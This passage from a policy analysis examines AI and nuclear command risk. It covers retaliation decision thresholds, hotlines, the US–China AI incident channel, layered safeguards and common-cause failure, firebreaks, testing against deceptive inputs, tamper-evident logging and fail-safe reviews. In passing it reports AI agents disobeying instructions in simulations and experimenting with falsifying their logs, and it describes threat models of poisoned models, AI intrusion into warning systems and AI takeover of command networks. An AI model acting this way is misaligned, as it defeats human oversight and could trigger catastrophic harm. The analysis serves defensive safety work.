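The left side is the odds that the attack is deliberate. These odds must be greater than the harm from wrongful retaliation divided by the harm from delay. If wrongful retaliation would do ten times as much harm as delay, the odds must be better than ten to one, a probability of more than 10 in 11, or about 91%.

| Cost of wrongful retaliation ÷ cost of delay | Confidence needed |
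|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

The leader needs to be at least 91% confident that someone ordered the attack, not just that a missile is coming. Suppose the sensors make it 99% certain that a missile is coming, as two independent alarms did in the earlier crisis example. If nine in ten such launches would be deliberate, the probability of a deliberate attack is 99% × 90%, or about 89%. That is just below the threshold, even though the leader is almost sure the missile is real. If AI makes unintended launches more common, better sensors alone won't solve this problem.

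AI could also weaken the common argument that the size of an attack shows whether it was deliberate. Stanislav Petrov reasoned in 1983 that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and by the same reasoning a thousand missiles would look deliberate. A technician's mistake is very unlikely to launch a thousand missiles, but an automated system with authority over a whole arsenal could launch that many after one false reading. A leader who knew that a rival had such a system could therefore be less sure that a large attack was deliberate.

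### What delay costs

Retaliation can't stop missiles already in flight, so waiting doesn't increase the number of people those missiles kill. The risks of waiting are mainly military, because the country may lose weapons, command posts and the chance to destroy enemy weapons that haven't been fired.

Forces that can survive a first strike reduce the harm from delay. Suppose wrongful retaliation does 100 units of harm. For a country whose missiles are all in silos, delay might do 50 units, so its leader would need to be only 67% sure before firing. For a country with most of its weapons on submarines at sea, delay might do 1 unit, so its leader could wait for much better evidence and fire only when 99% sure. This advantage depends on communications, because submarines can't retaliate if they never receive the order.

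A leader can wait in stages, although the calculation treats waiting as a single choice. A few minutes might be enough for a second sensor to report, and a few more for the rival to answer a call. Once a warhead explodes, the leader knows the alarm was real but still doesn't know whether anyone ordered the launch. Each stage is worthwhile only if it is likely to bring evidence that could change the decision.

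The calculation also assumes that retaliation is the right response to a deliberate attack. Some people think that once deterrence has failed, killing millions of people in the attacking country would serve no purpose. On that view, delaying retaliation would do no harm, and no level of confidence that the attack was deliberate would justify a strike.

### The deterrence argument for a prompt response

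The main objection to waiting is that enemies would know about it in advance. If they expected the target to wait until it was 99% sure, they might disguise an attack as an accident, or hope to destroy the target's weapons and leaders while it waited. A policy of prompt retaliation might deter such an attack, and a calculation that considers only what happens after the launch leaves out this benefit.

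Whether the policy is justified depends on how many attacks it prevents and how many wrongful retaliations it causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that it cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If a wrongful retaliation would be as bad as a deliberate attack, the policy is justified only if it causes fewer than one wrongful retaliation every 10,000 years on average. In 1979 and early 1980, the United States held about 2.7 serious conferences a year about possible attacks. At that rate, each conference would need to have less than about a 1 in 27,000 chance of ending in a wrongful strike.

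No government could show that its procedures were that safe. But the benefit of prompt retaliation is just as hard to measure, so its supporters can reasonably say that the calculation doesn't prove them wrong.

A better reply is that deterrence depends mainly on whether retaliation will come, and much less on how soon. An attacker that expects to lose its cities tomorrow has almost as much reason to hold back as one that expects to lose them in half an hour. This argument is strong for countries with submarines and reliable communications. It is weaker for a country that might lose nearly all its weapons in a first strike, because a country that waits could be left unable to retaliate.

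### Hotlines and accident agreements

Contact with the rival is one of the few things that could change a leader's estimate within minutes. The best-known channel is the Moscow–Washington hotline, which the two governments set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried written messages, not the phone calls shown in films, so translators had time to work and there was less room for misunderstanding.

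In June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to explain an ambiguous military move. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War, and US aircraft were flying towards it. Johnson told the Soviet leadership that the aircraft were going to help the ship, not to join the war.

Four years later, the two countries signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, often called the Accidents Agreement. It has no expiry date. As FAS summarises it, each side pledged to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to use the hotline when a situation needed "prompt clarification". The agreement also has several more specific duties:

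- Each side must immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war.
- The side whose weapon is involved must try to make it harmless or destroy it.
- Each side must notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems, where this could create a risk of war.
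- Each side must give advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

The word "unexplained" is especially useful for an AI-initiated launch, because a government's duty to notify begins even if it hasn't worked out whether an AI, a fault or a saboteur was responsible. The duty concerning interference could also cover an AI agent that broke into a warning system without launching anything.

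In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, which created permanently staffed offices in Washington and Moscow for exchanging official notices. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, a 1988 agreement extended advance notice to test launches of long-range missiles in general, whereas earlier agreements had covered only some.

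*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that staff test the line between the centres every two hours, with a person at each end. The centres mostly send routine notices required by treaties, but they can also send urgent messages on any subject. Gottemoeller and Zhukov admit it is hard to measure how much the centres have reduced the risk of war. Regular use of the line is still an advantage in an emergency, because staff would know it worked.

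A notice also has to reach the people watching the screens. Norway told Russia in advance about the research rocket that caused the January 1995 alarm, but the message never got to the radar crews.

India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement on 21 February 2007, originally for five years, and later extended it. Each must immediately tell the other about an accident involving its nuclear weapons that could spread radioactive fallout across the border or create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement didn't clearly apply to the BrahMos accident of 2022, because India treats that missile as a conventional weapon. A separate agreement on missile tests covers ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. An agreement that covers only nuclear weapons leaves out some of the accidents most likely to cause confusion.

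### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. China confirmed the agreement the next day in a statement that Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) summarised. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In both, the channel is separate from a broader dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

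According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi seemed convinced of the need for an emergency channel when he met American leaders in California in 2023. At talks in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls instead. Officials took up the idea of a channel again in 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

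The September announcement left out most of what officials would need to use the channel. It gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Progress since then has been slow. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, said that according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two countries were still establishing the channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen eight days later. Trump then announced that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump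 as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. By late November, there was no public sign that the channel was open. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on what should trigger a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings but many more of them, while under Chan's the first message might come only after people had been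 hurt.

Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. A government can't warn another about an incident that a company hasn't reported, and companies can be slow to report, as OpenAI was in the Medicare case.

Technical staff could run the channel for most incidents, but they would be the wrong people to deal with a missile in flight. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might be more useful for this purpose.

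A working hotline is useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. The balloon was harmless by then, but if a government refused a call while a missile was in flight, the other side could easily take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

China, Russia and the United States also promised at Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, in a joint statement that Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration doesn't mention AI or accidental launches. The dialogue would be a good place to extend the duties in the Accidents Agreement to China, which is not a party to it.

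### False claims that a machine did it

A hotline lets a country deny responsibility quickly, but a deliberate attacker can use it too. An attacker who blames an AI might delay retaliation, divide the target's allies and gain time for a second strike. The excuse becomes more believable as countries put more AI into their command systems.

A denial is useful evidence only to the extent that an innocent government is more likely to make it than a guilty one. Suppose the target thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. If every innocent government would blame an accident and 80% of guilty ones would too, the denial lowers that chance only to about 44%. If the rival instead visibly stands down its remaining nuclear forces, which 80% of innocent governments but only 5% of guilty ones would do, the chance falls from 50% to about 6%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate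 why an action that would put a real attacker at a disadvantage is much more convincing than a statement.

Several things would make a denial more credible:

- **An early warning.** The rival reports the launch before the target asks about it, giving up any advantage of surprise.
- **Help with defence.** It reveals the missile's type, course and likely point of impact, so that the target can try to intercept it or move people to shelter.
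- **Visible restraint.** It stands down its other forces where the target's satellites can see them, and no more missiles follow.
- **Access afterwards.** It lets foreign investigators examine the launch site, the records and the AI.

The claim also should not be more precise than the evidence allows. A government could learn within minutes that nobody had given a valid launch order. It would need longer to establish that an AI had acted by its own choice, so a government that immediately blamed its AI would be guessing or lying. A more believable message would be "We did not order this and don't yet know what happened."

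*Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel filmed two years later, depicts an extreme case of this problem. An equipment failure sends American bombers to attack Moscow. The US president helps the Soviet forces shoot them down, but one gets through. To prove that the attack was an accident and prevent a full nuclear war, he orders an American crew to destroy New York.

A real government would have less drastic options, but even standing down its forces would be dangerous if the target didn't believe the denial and retaliated. An innocent government might refuse for that reason, so refusal wouldn't prove guilt. A phased stand-down could reduce the danger, for example by starting with land-based missiles while submarines stayed at sea.

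A target country could also announce in advance that it would treat every launch from a rival's territory as deliberate. This would remove the rival's incentive to lie about the cause and give it a strong reason to keep its weapons safe. But if a launch were accidental, the country would have to start a nuclear war over it or break its promise. It would be safer to promise to hold the rival responsible for every launch, such as by demanding compensation, but to use nuclear retaliation only for attacks that were probably deliberate.

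Promises of human control might also discourage governments from using AI as an excuse for an attack. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, although VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. A government that had made such a promise could still blame an AI, but it would have to admit that it had broken the promise or failed to enforce it.

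### When a third party wants a war

Both governments might be telling the truth while a third party tries to make them fight. Cold War strategists called this a catalytic war. The third party could be a smaller state, a terrorist group or even an AI agent. It might put false missiles on a warning screen, fire a real one from a submarine, or smuggle in a nuclear bomb and leave evidence implicating a rival.

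A crisis would be the obvious time for a third party to try to provoke a war, because each side would already expect an attack from the other. Leaders therefore need to be careful about treating the crisis itself as evidence against the rival. If a crisis makes a deliberate attack and a provocation each 100 times more likely, the relative odds of the two after an explosion are the same as they would have been before the crisis. Leaders could learn more from the size of the attack. A third party could probably manage only one weapon or a few, whereas a rival trying to destroy a country's nuclear forces would need many. But a rival might begin with a single missile aimed at leaders or communications, so a small attack isn't proof of provocation.

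Scientists can analyse the debris from a nuclear explosion to learn what material the bomb contained and something about its design, then compare the results with what they know about different countries' weapons. But collecting and studying the debris is likely to take days or longer. Even a match with one country's weapons wouldn't show that its government had ordered the attack, because someone might have stolen the bomb.

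The two governments could find the cause faster by comparing records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. One would know what its sensors had detected, and the other would know where its missiles and submarines were. Rival governments would be far more reluctant to share than the two companies were, because submarine locations are among their most closely guarded secrets. But they could agree beforehand to exchange less sensitive information, such as whether any land-based missile had left its silo.

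A capable saboteur would try to prevent that exchange by cutting the hotline or sending false messages over it. Washington and Moscow test the line every two hours, which would help staff notice if it went dead, and the people at each end could question a suspicious message. But a failed line might have an ordinary cause, as in SAC's 1961 alarm. A second line that shared no equipment with the first would let the two governments keep talking while engineers found the cause.

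## Designing command systems that no single fault, intruder or AI can set off

A nuclear weapon has to work whenever its owner orders it to, and at no other time. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the first requirement positive control and the second negative control. Improving one often weakens the other. An extra lock makes a stolen bomb harder to detonate, but after a president gives a valid order, the lock may jam or its code may fail to arrive.

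The conflict is clearest when communications fail. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces one of the first known uses of "fail-safe" in nuclear operations to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum about bombers. Crews could take off on a warning but would not continue to their targets without a specific order, so they would not attack if the order never reached them. In the Soviet Perimeter system, by contrast, losing contact with the leadership was one of the conditions for a launch.

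### Safeguards on the weapon and its crew

The main safeguards against wrongful use are decades old.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Nobody can launch or detonate a weapon alone | One rogue or mistaken officer | Two officers who believe the same false information |
| Coded lock | The weapon stays inert until someone enters a code | Thieves, and crews acting without orders | Anyone who has the right code |
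| Authenticated order | The crew checks that the order is genuine | Forged orders | A genuine order given by mistake |
| Arm/safe switch | A physical switch blocks detonation even if other safety steps fail | Accidents in storage, transport or flight | A weapon that its crew has armed |
| Flight sensor | A switch closes only in the conditions of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration | Fires and crashes on the ground | A missile that is really in flight |

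These safeguards must all let a valid order through, so they protect far better against an intruder than against an AI that misleads a president into giving one.

An accident in January 1961 showed why one safeguard is not enough. A B-52 broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs fell under its parachute, much as if the crew had dropped it. The fall completed several of the steps that lead to detonation, but the arm/safe switch was still set to safe. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that this one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe.

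People may also weaken a safeguard they think will get in their way. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years so that the locks could not delay a launch. The Air Force says it never used such a code. Whoever is right, designers have to expect pressure to weaken any restriction that slows down an AI tool.

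The crews are another safeguard, and the United States screens them under a Personnel Reliability Program. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment argues that this screening will have to expand as AI enters command systems. He cites reported cases of people whose behaviour changed after they interacted with AI systems. The two-person rule is also much weaker if both officers have spent months relying on the same AI assistant.

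### The one-in-a-billion standard

US officials struggled to decide how safe a nuclear weapon should be. A 1955 Army study compared accidental explosions with natural disasters that Americans already tolerated. A critic objected that the comparison ignored how the public would react. A later limit of one in a million did not make clear whether it applied per year or over a weapon's lifetime. With about 30,000 weapons, a limit of one in a million per weapon per year would have allowed an accidental nuclear explosion about every 33 years on average.

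In January 1966 a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain, and in January 1968 another crashed in Greenland. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, though there was no nuclear explosion. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy matters, issued the standards that still bear his name:

- In normal storage and operation, the probability that a weapon detonates prematurely must be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime.
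- In abnormal conditions, such as a burning aircraft or a sinking submarine, it must be no more than one in a million.

If 30,000 weapons each exactly met the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance that at least one would detonate in normal conditions during their lifetimes would be about 1 in 33,000.

Nobody could show by testing that the failure rate is below one in a billion, since it would take about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident. Designers instead rely on physical properties that they can analyse. They put a barrier around the parts that cause detonation, so that stray electricity can't reach them. The barrier opens only to a signal that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Other essential parts fail early in a fire, which makes the weapon inoperable before the heat can weaken the barrier.

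This standard covers accidental detonation, not accidental launch. A warhead that meets it will still explode if a missile carries it to a target on a mistaken order. The reasoning behind the standard also assumes that hazards, such as lightning, aren't deliberate attempts to get past the barrier, but an intruder or an AI agent might try one signal after another until it opens.

### What a shared cause does to three safeguards

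If three safeguards each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion times (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000).

Now suppose 1% of each safeguard's failures come from something that disables all three at once, such as a bad software update. The chance of such a failure is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. The system is therefore 10,000 times more likely to fail than it seemed, even though each safeguard is as reliable as before.

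| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 1% of failures are common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 100,000 |

A fourth safeguard adds almost nothing, because the shared cause defeats it too. Making each of the three safeguards ten times more reliable would cut the chance that all three fail only tenfold, to about one in a million, if 1% of failures still came from the shared cause. At the original reliability, engineers would have to cut that share from 1 in 100 to about 1 in a million to get back near one in a billion.

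These figures are illustrative, and nobody has published a measured fraction for a nuclear command system. The fraction could be far higher for an intruder than for random faults, because an intruder looks for the one point that defeats every safeguard. Finding such points requires tracing what each safeguard depends on, including its power supply, software, suppliers and maintenance staff. The telephone lines that went dead in 1961 were assumed to be independent because nobody had traced them to the place where they met.

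### Where AI could create the link

A Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 identified eight areas of nuclear work where states might use AI, including monitoring, planning, advice to leaders, communications and maintenance. A classifier shared by several sensors is a possible common cause of failure within one area, but a model shared across areas could cause failures in several at once.

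One company's model could be used to summarise the warning data, draft the president's options and check messages for tampering. If someone had poisoned the model, it could falsely report an attack, draft options for responding to it, and find nothing wrong in the security check. Officers might mistake these consistent results for three separate confirmations. Buying the tools from three companies would not necessarily help, since all three might have adapted the same underlying model.

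Some of this concentration is deliberate. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a NORAD system that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to be held in separate systems, so operators couldn't see it all together. Now that they can, they can assess threats faster.

Maintenance is a less obvious way for an AI to reach the safeguards. The federation's roundtable report recommends starting with lower-risk uses such as maintenance, logistics and finding security flaws. That is sensible if the concern is wrong answers, because a bad prediction about a worn part would usually just waste a technician's time. But a tool that scans or updates computers throughout the command system could reach more safeguards than one that advises the president. A model that writes the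 software for several safeguards raises the same problem. Governments should therefore rank an AI's risk by which systems it can reach as well as by its purpose.

### Closing some functions to AI

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that AI should have no launch authority and no open-ended authority over the use of forces, and that AI tools for advising leaders should have tightly limited roles. Engineers could turn this into a list of actions that no AI account can take, such as approving an order, handling launch codes, raising an alert level, extending its own permissions or deleting a record.

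Some agents in Xu and colleagues' simulations disobeyed their written instructions, so the equipment would have to enforce the list, for example by giving an agent no access to the codes.

New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues against keeping AI too far from the launch decision. It says a US president in a crisis probably has a fairly limited set of strikes that planners prepared in advance, so more AI support could help. A president who could choose only between a large strike and none might want a smaller option. But nobody would have time to examine a plan that software had just produced. Planners could get much of the benefit by using AI to draft more options in peacetime, when they have time to check them.

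Barring AI from the launch decision also doesn't stop false information from reaching the people who make it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that, because of automation bias, human control of the final decision may not stop an AI's mistake from causing a disaster. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project starts from the similar view that requiring human action is necessary but can't prevent every kind of accident.

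### Separation and firebreaks

The simplest way to stop an AI from sending a launch order is not to connect it to the launch network. It could still receive sensor data through a link whose hardware carries signals in only one direction. Officers would read its conclusions on a separate screen.

Separation slows updates because staff have to bring them in by hand, and each update is a chance for someone to bring in malware. Stuxnet reached Natanz even though the plant's control systems were not on the internet. Separation also doesn't stop an officer from acting on false information on the screen.

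US modernisation plans would also connect nuclear command to more systems. Hays describes a move from analogue to digital equipment, and says nuclear command has to fit into a wider effort to link all the armed forces' networks. General Cotton has said AI could help combine nuclear and conventional operations. Keeping nuclear command separate would sacrifice some of the speed and shared information these plans are meant to provide.

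Where systems have to connect, a firebreak, or built-in pause, can keep an error from spreading. Stock exchanges similarly suspend trading automatically after prices fall suddenly. In a command system, a firebreak might stop an AI-generated alert from automatically changing the readiness of forces elsewhere until someone had checked the direct sensor data. Such a pause would have kept the Pacific Command's airborne command post on the ground during the false alarm of June 1980.

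An enemy who knew what triggered the pause might trigger it just before attacking. To limit this danger, the firebreak should stop only the automatic steps and let people continue manually. The manual route would be slower, and crews would have to practise it.

Some delay may be useful in itself. One panellist at the federation's roundtable argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human contact take time. The Pentagon, by contrast, aims in its AI strategy for faster adoption, which it describes as a race. A pause is least risky for a state whose forces would survive an attack.

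The Federation of American Scientists also uses "firebreak" for a rule against tools gradually taking on new purposes. A tool approved for sorting satellite images might slowly become a tool for judging attacks because officers find it useful. Under the rule, it would need a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before being used that way. The main objection is that this process causes delay, and staff who find it too slow may use the tool informally, which is harder to detect.

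These ideas have had little practical testing. The European Leadership Network describes earlier recommendations as "tentative and scattershot". In a joint project, the network, the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab plan to list specific measures, try them in tabletop exercises and then ask whether they would suit countries other than the United States.

### Checks that don't use AI

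An ordinary program or a fixed circuit can test an AI's output against rules that people wrote in advance. It might check whether a supposed missile is moving in a physically possible way, whether the raw data show a launch, or whether an order has a valid code. Mishra and Reiner note that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable.

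Such checks can be wrong too, as the Soviet satellite software was in 1983. They are useful because they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reasons as a learned model. That advantage disappears if the check uses data that the AI has already processed.

More checks also mean more chances to block a valid order. Suppose each of three independent checks wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 invalid orders and wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 valid ones.

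| Rule for accepting an order | Chance that an invalid order gets through | Chance that a valid order fails |
|---|---|---|
| All three checks must pass | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 330 |
| At least two must pass | About 1 in 330,000 | About 1 in 330,000 |
| At least one must pass | About 1 in 330 | 1 in a billion |

None of these rules achieves one in a billion in both columns, and a common cause of failure would make the figures worse. The location of the checks also matters. A state with hundreds of missiles can put a strict check on each, because it can tolerate one missile failing to fire. The same check at a point that every order passes through could disable the whole arsenal, so an enemy would have good reason to attack that point.

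### Testing against deceptive inputs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a standard set of tests for AI in NC3 and in the upkeep of warheads. It covers three risks:

- To find out how often a model confidently makes things up, testers would use data like those it would meet in service, some of them secret.
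- To measure automation bias, they would watch real operators use the model while tired, distracted or under pressure.
- To test security, they would attack the model and its operators together, for instance with misleading sensor data or instructions hidden in a message.

Testing the operators along with the model is a good idea, because a model that is right 99% of the time can make a team worse at catching false alarms if the team stops checking its output. Testers could measure this by comparing how often the same crews catch a false alarm with and without the AI.

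If a model makes no dangerous error in 3,000 suitable trials, testers can be 95% confident only that the rate of such errors is below about 1 in 1,000, which is far from one in a billion. The result applies only to situations like the ones they tried, and an attacker will look for others. Testing also can't rule out a well-hidden trigger. The Arms Control Association says no simulation can capture the complexity of the whole command system in a real crisis, though it still considers exercises crucial. Old results may no longer hold after the model is updated, so frequent updates are hard to combine with thorough testing.

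Keeping the assessments independent would also be difficult. Under the federation's proposal, the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would run them. Strategic Command knows the conditions best, but it also wants the tools. Physicists who advised Congress on nuclear weapon safety in 1990 faced a similar problem. They were troubled that officials had left serious issues unattended for at least a decade, and recommended permanent teams that would challenge designs and procedures and could take unresolved disputes directly to the secretaries of defence and energy. AI testers would need a similar right to appeal to officials above those who ordered the system.

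### Records for finding the cause

None of these measures is certain to work, so the system should also keep the evidence that investigators would need. The Federation of American Scientists calls for auditable lines of accountability. For an AI tool, that would mean recording:

- every input, in the form in which it arrived
- the digital fingerprint of the model that was running, with its settings and standing instructions
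- everything the model produced and every tool it used
- what each officer saw, what they approved and when

A record is tamper-evident if nobody can change it without leaving a trace. One way to do this is to include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later alters an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A forger would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change, so several custodians should hold copies on equipment that doesn't allow changes. The AI agent must not be able to write to the log directly, since the OpenAI agents of July 2026 experimented with falsifying their logs.

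Such a record could also help a government convince a rival that a launch was unintended. Every hour, the government could send the rival the latest fingerprint, which would reveal nothing about the entries behind it. After an accident, it could disclose the relevant entries, and the rival could confirm that they hadn't been changed since. A government planning a deliberate attack could still prepare false entries, but it would have to do so before the launch and make them agree with whatever the rival's sensors detected.

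Complete records would be extremely valuable to spies because they would show how a state detects attacks and how its leaders respond. Leaders and officers may also resist having every hesitation recorded. A government could reduce the risk from spies by encrypting the entries and splitting the key among several offices, though investigators would then need longer to open them.

Designers must also decide what happens if the recorder fails. If a launch order can't proceed without a working recorder, an enemy can block retaliation by breaking it. If the order can proceed, an intruder will try to disable the recorder before doing anything else. A reasonable compromise is to let a human order go ahead without a record but stop any AI tool whose actions aren't being recorded. Officers would lose the AI's help at a bad moment, so they would have to be able to work without it.

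### Fail-safe reviews

Fail-safe reviews look for weaknesses in all these safeguards together. The best-known one began after Senator Sam Nunn pressed for it near the end of the Cold War. Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, chartered a committee led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. From 1990 to 1992 it examined whether US command systems could both prevent unauthorised use and reliably carry out authorised orders. The committee heard from outside experts, had teams challenge its work and took account of dissenting views, according to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that campaigns for such reviews.

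Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, credits the committee with more than 50 steps to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Most remain classified. The clearest known result is that the Navy put coded controls on its submarine missiles, which NTI thinks the Navy finished doing in 1996 or 1997. This is good evidence that an outside review can change something important, though it doesn't show how useful the other steps were.

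The committee also studied devices that could destroy or disable a weapon after launch. NTI lists five options, called passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source, but doesn't define them. There is little public information on what the committee recommended or whether anyone acted on it. Such a device would be very useful after an AI-initiated launch, and would help the United States and Russia meet their duty under the 1971 Accidents Agreement to try to make the weapon harmless. But an enemy who learned how to send the signal to destroy or disable a weapon could use it against a legitimate retaliation. An AI that had taken over the command network might also block the signal, unless it travelled by a separate route.

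In December 2021, Congress required a second review, to be as independent as the first. The law cited new threats in cyber, space and information warfare. The review ended in 2024, but its findings are not public, so outsiders still can't tell how closely the reviewers looked at AI. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* says that Congress received a briefing. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results, but NTI worked with Congress on the law and is probably better informed.

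Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (NTI, September 2026) argues that every nuclear-armed state now needs a fail-safe review that covers AI. Williams says earlier reviews relied on three assumptions that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that people can adequately test the technology. She also wants reviewers to examine intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting as well as command systems.

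Williams's point about testing seems the strongest, because learned models are hard to verify. Even before AI, NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980 cast doubt on the assumption that systems behave as designed. She also writes that AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear specialists don't understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expert, and governments would have to give some outsiders access to very secret systems.

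A useful first step would be to list every AI tool in or near the command system, with what it can reach, who can change it and which other tools share its model, data or supplier. Reviewers could then look for any single cause that could affect several tools at once. The list would have to be secret, because an attacker could use it to find weak points.

Timing is also a problem, because the two American reviews finished 32 years apart, while a commercial AI model may change several times a year. Andreasen wants regular reviews. It would make sense to add a smaller review whenever an AI tool gains a new function, connection or underlying model. This would delay improvements, including security fixes, so urgent repairs would need a faster process.

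Only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind. According to Berghofer, France has a legal system of government control that separates those who secure its weapons from those who would use them, and it reports to parliament. Britain has a secretive group that seems to monitor weaknesses in its deterrent. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* lists workshops on the subject with partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, and a February 2026 statement in which 75 senior figures called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards.

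A state can carry out a review without a treaty or waiting for its rivals. But its rivals can't see whether the review was thorough or whether the government fixed the problems it found. Governments could still share their methods, such as how they search for common causes of failure or test crews who use AI, without revealing any particular weakness.

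## Keeping and checking promises of human control

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. None of them has signed a treaty requiring it, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether they are keeping their word.

### What each state has promised

In 2022, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper on responsible practices to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States promised a "human in the loop" in its Nuclear Posture Review, a policy document from the same year. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a shorter statement about human control at a summit in Lima.

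*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. India has since stated one, which the Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari announced to the UN's disarmament committee on 19 October 2026, according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026).

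| State | What it has promised | Legal force | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France | To keep people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (2022) | Political statement | Repeated it in October 2025, but voted against the UN resolution |
| United States | The same joint wording; a "human in the loop" (2022); the 2024 statement with China; section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 | Political statements, and a law that sets out a policy | Repeated the joint wording in October 2025, but voted against the UN resolution |
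| China | To "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024, with the United States) | Political statement | Abstained on the UN resolution |
| India | "The decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (2026) | Statement to a UN committee | Abstained in 2025, before making this statement |
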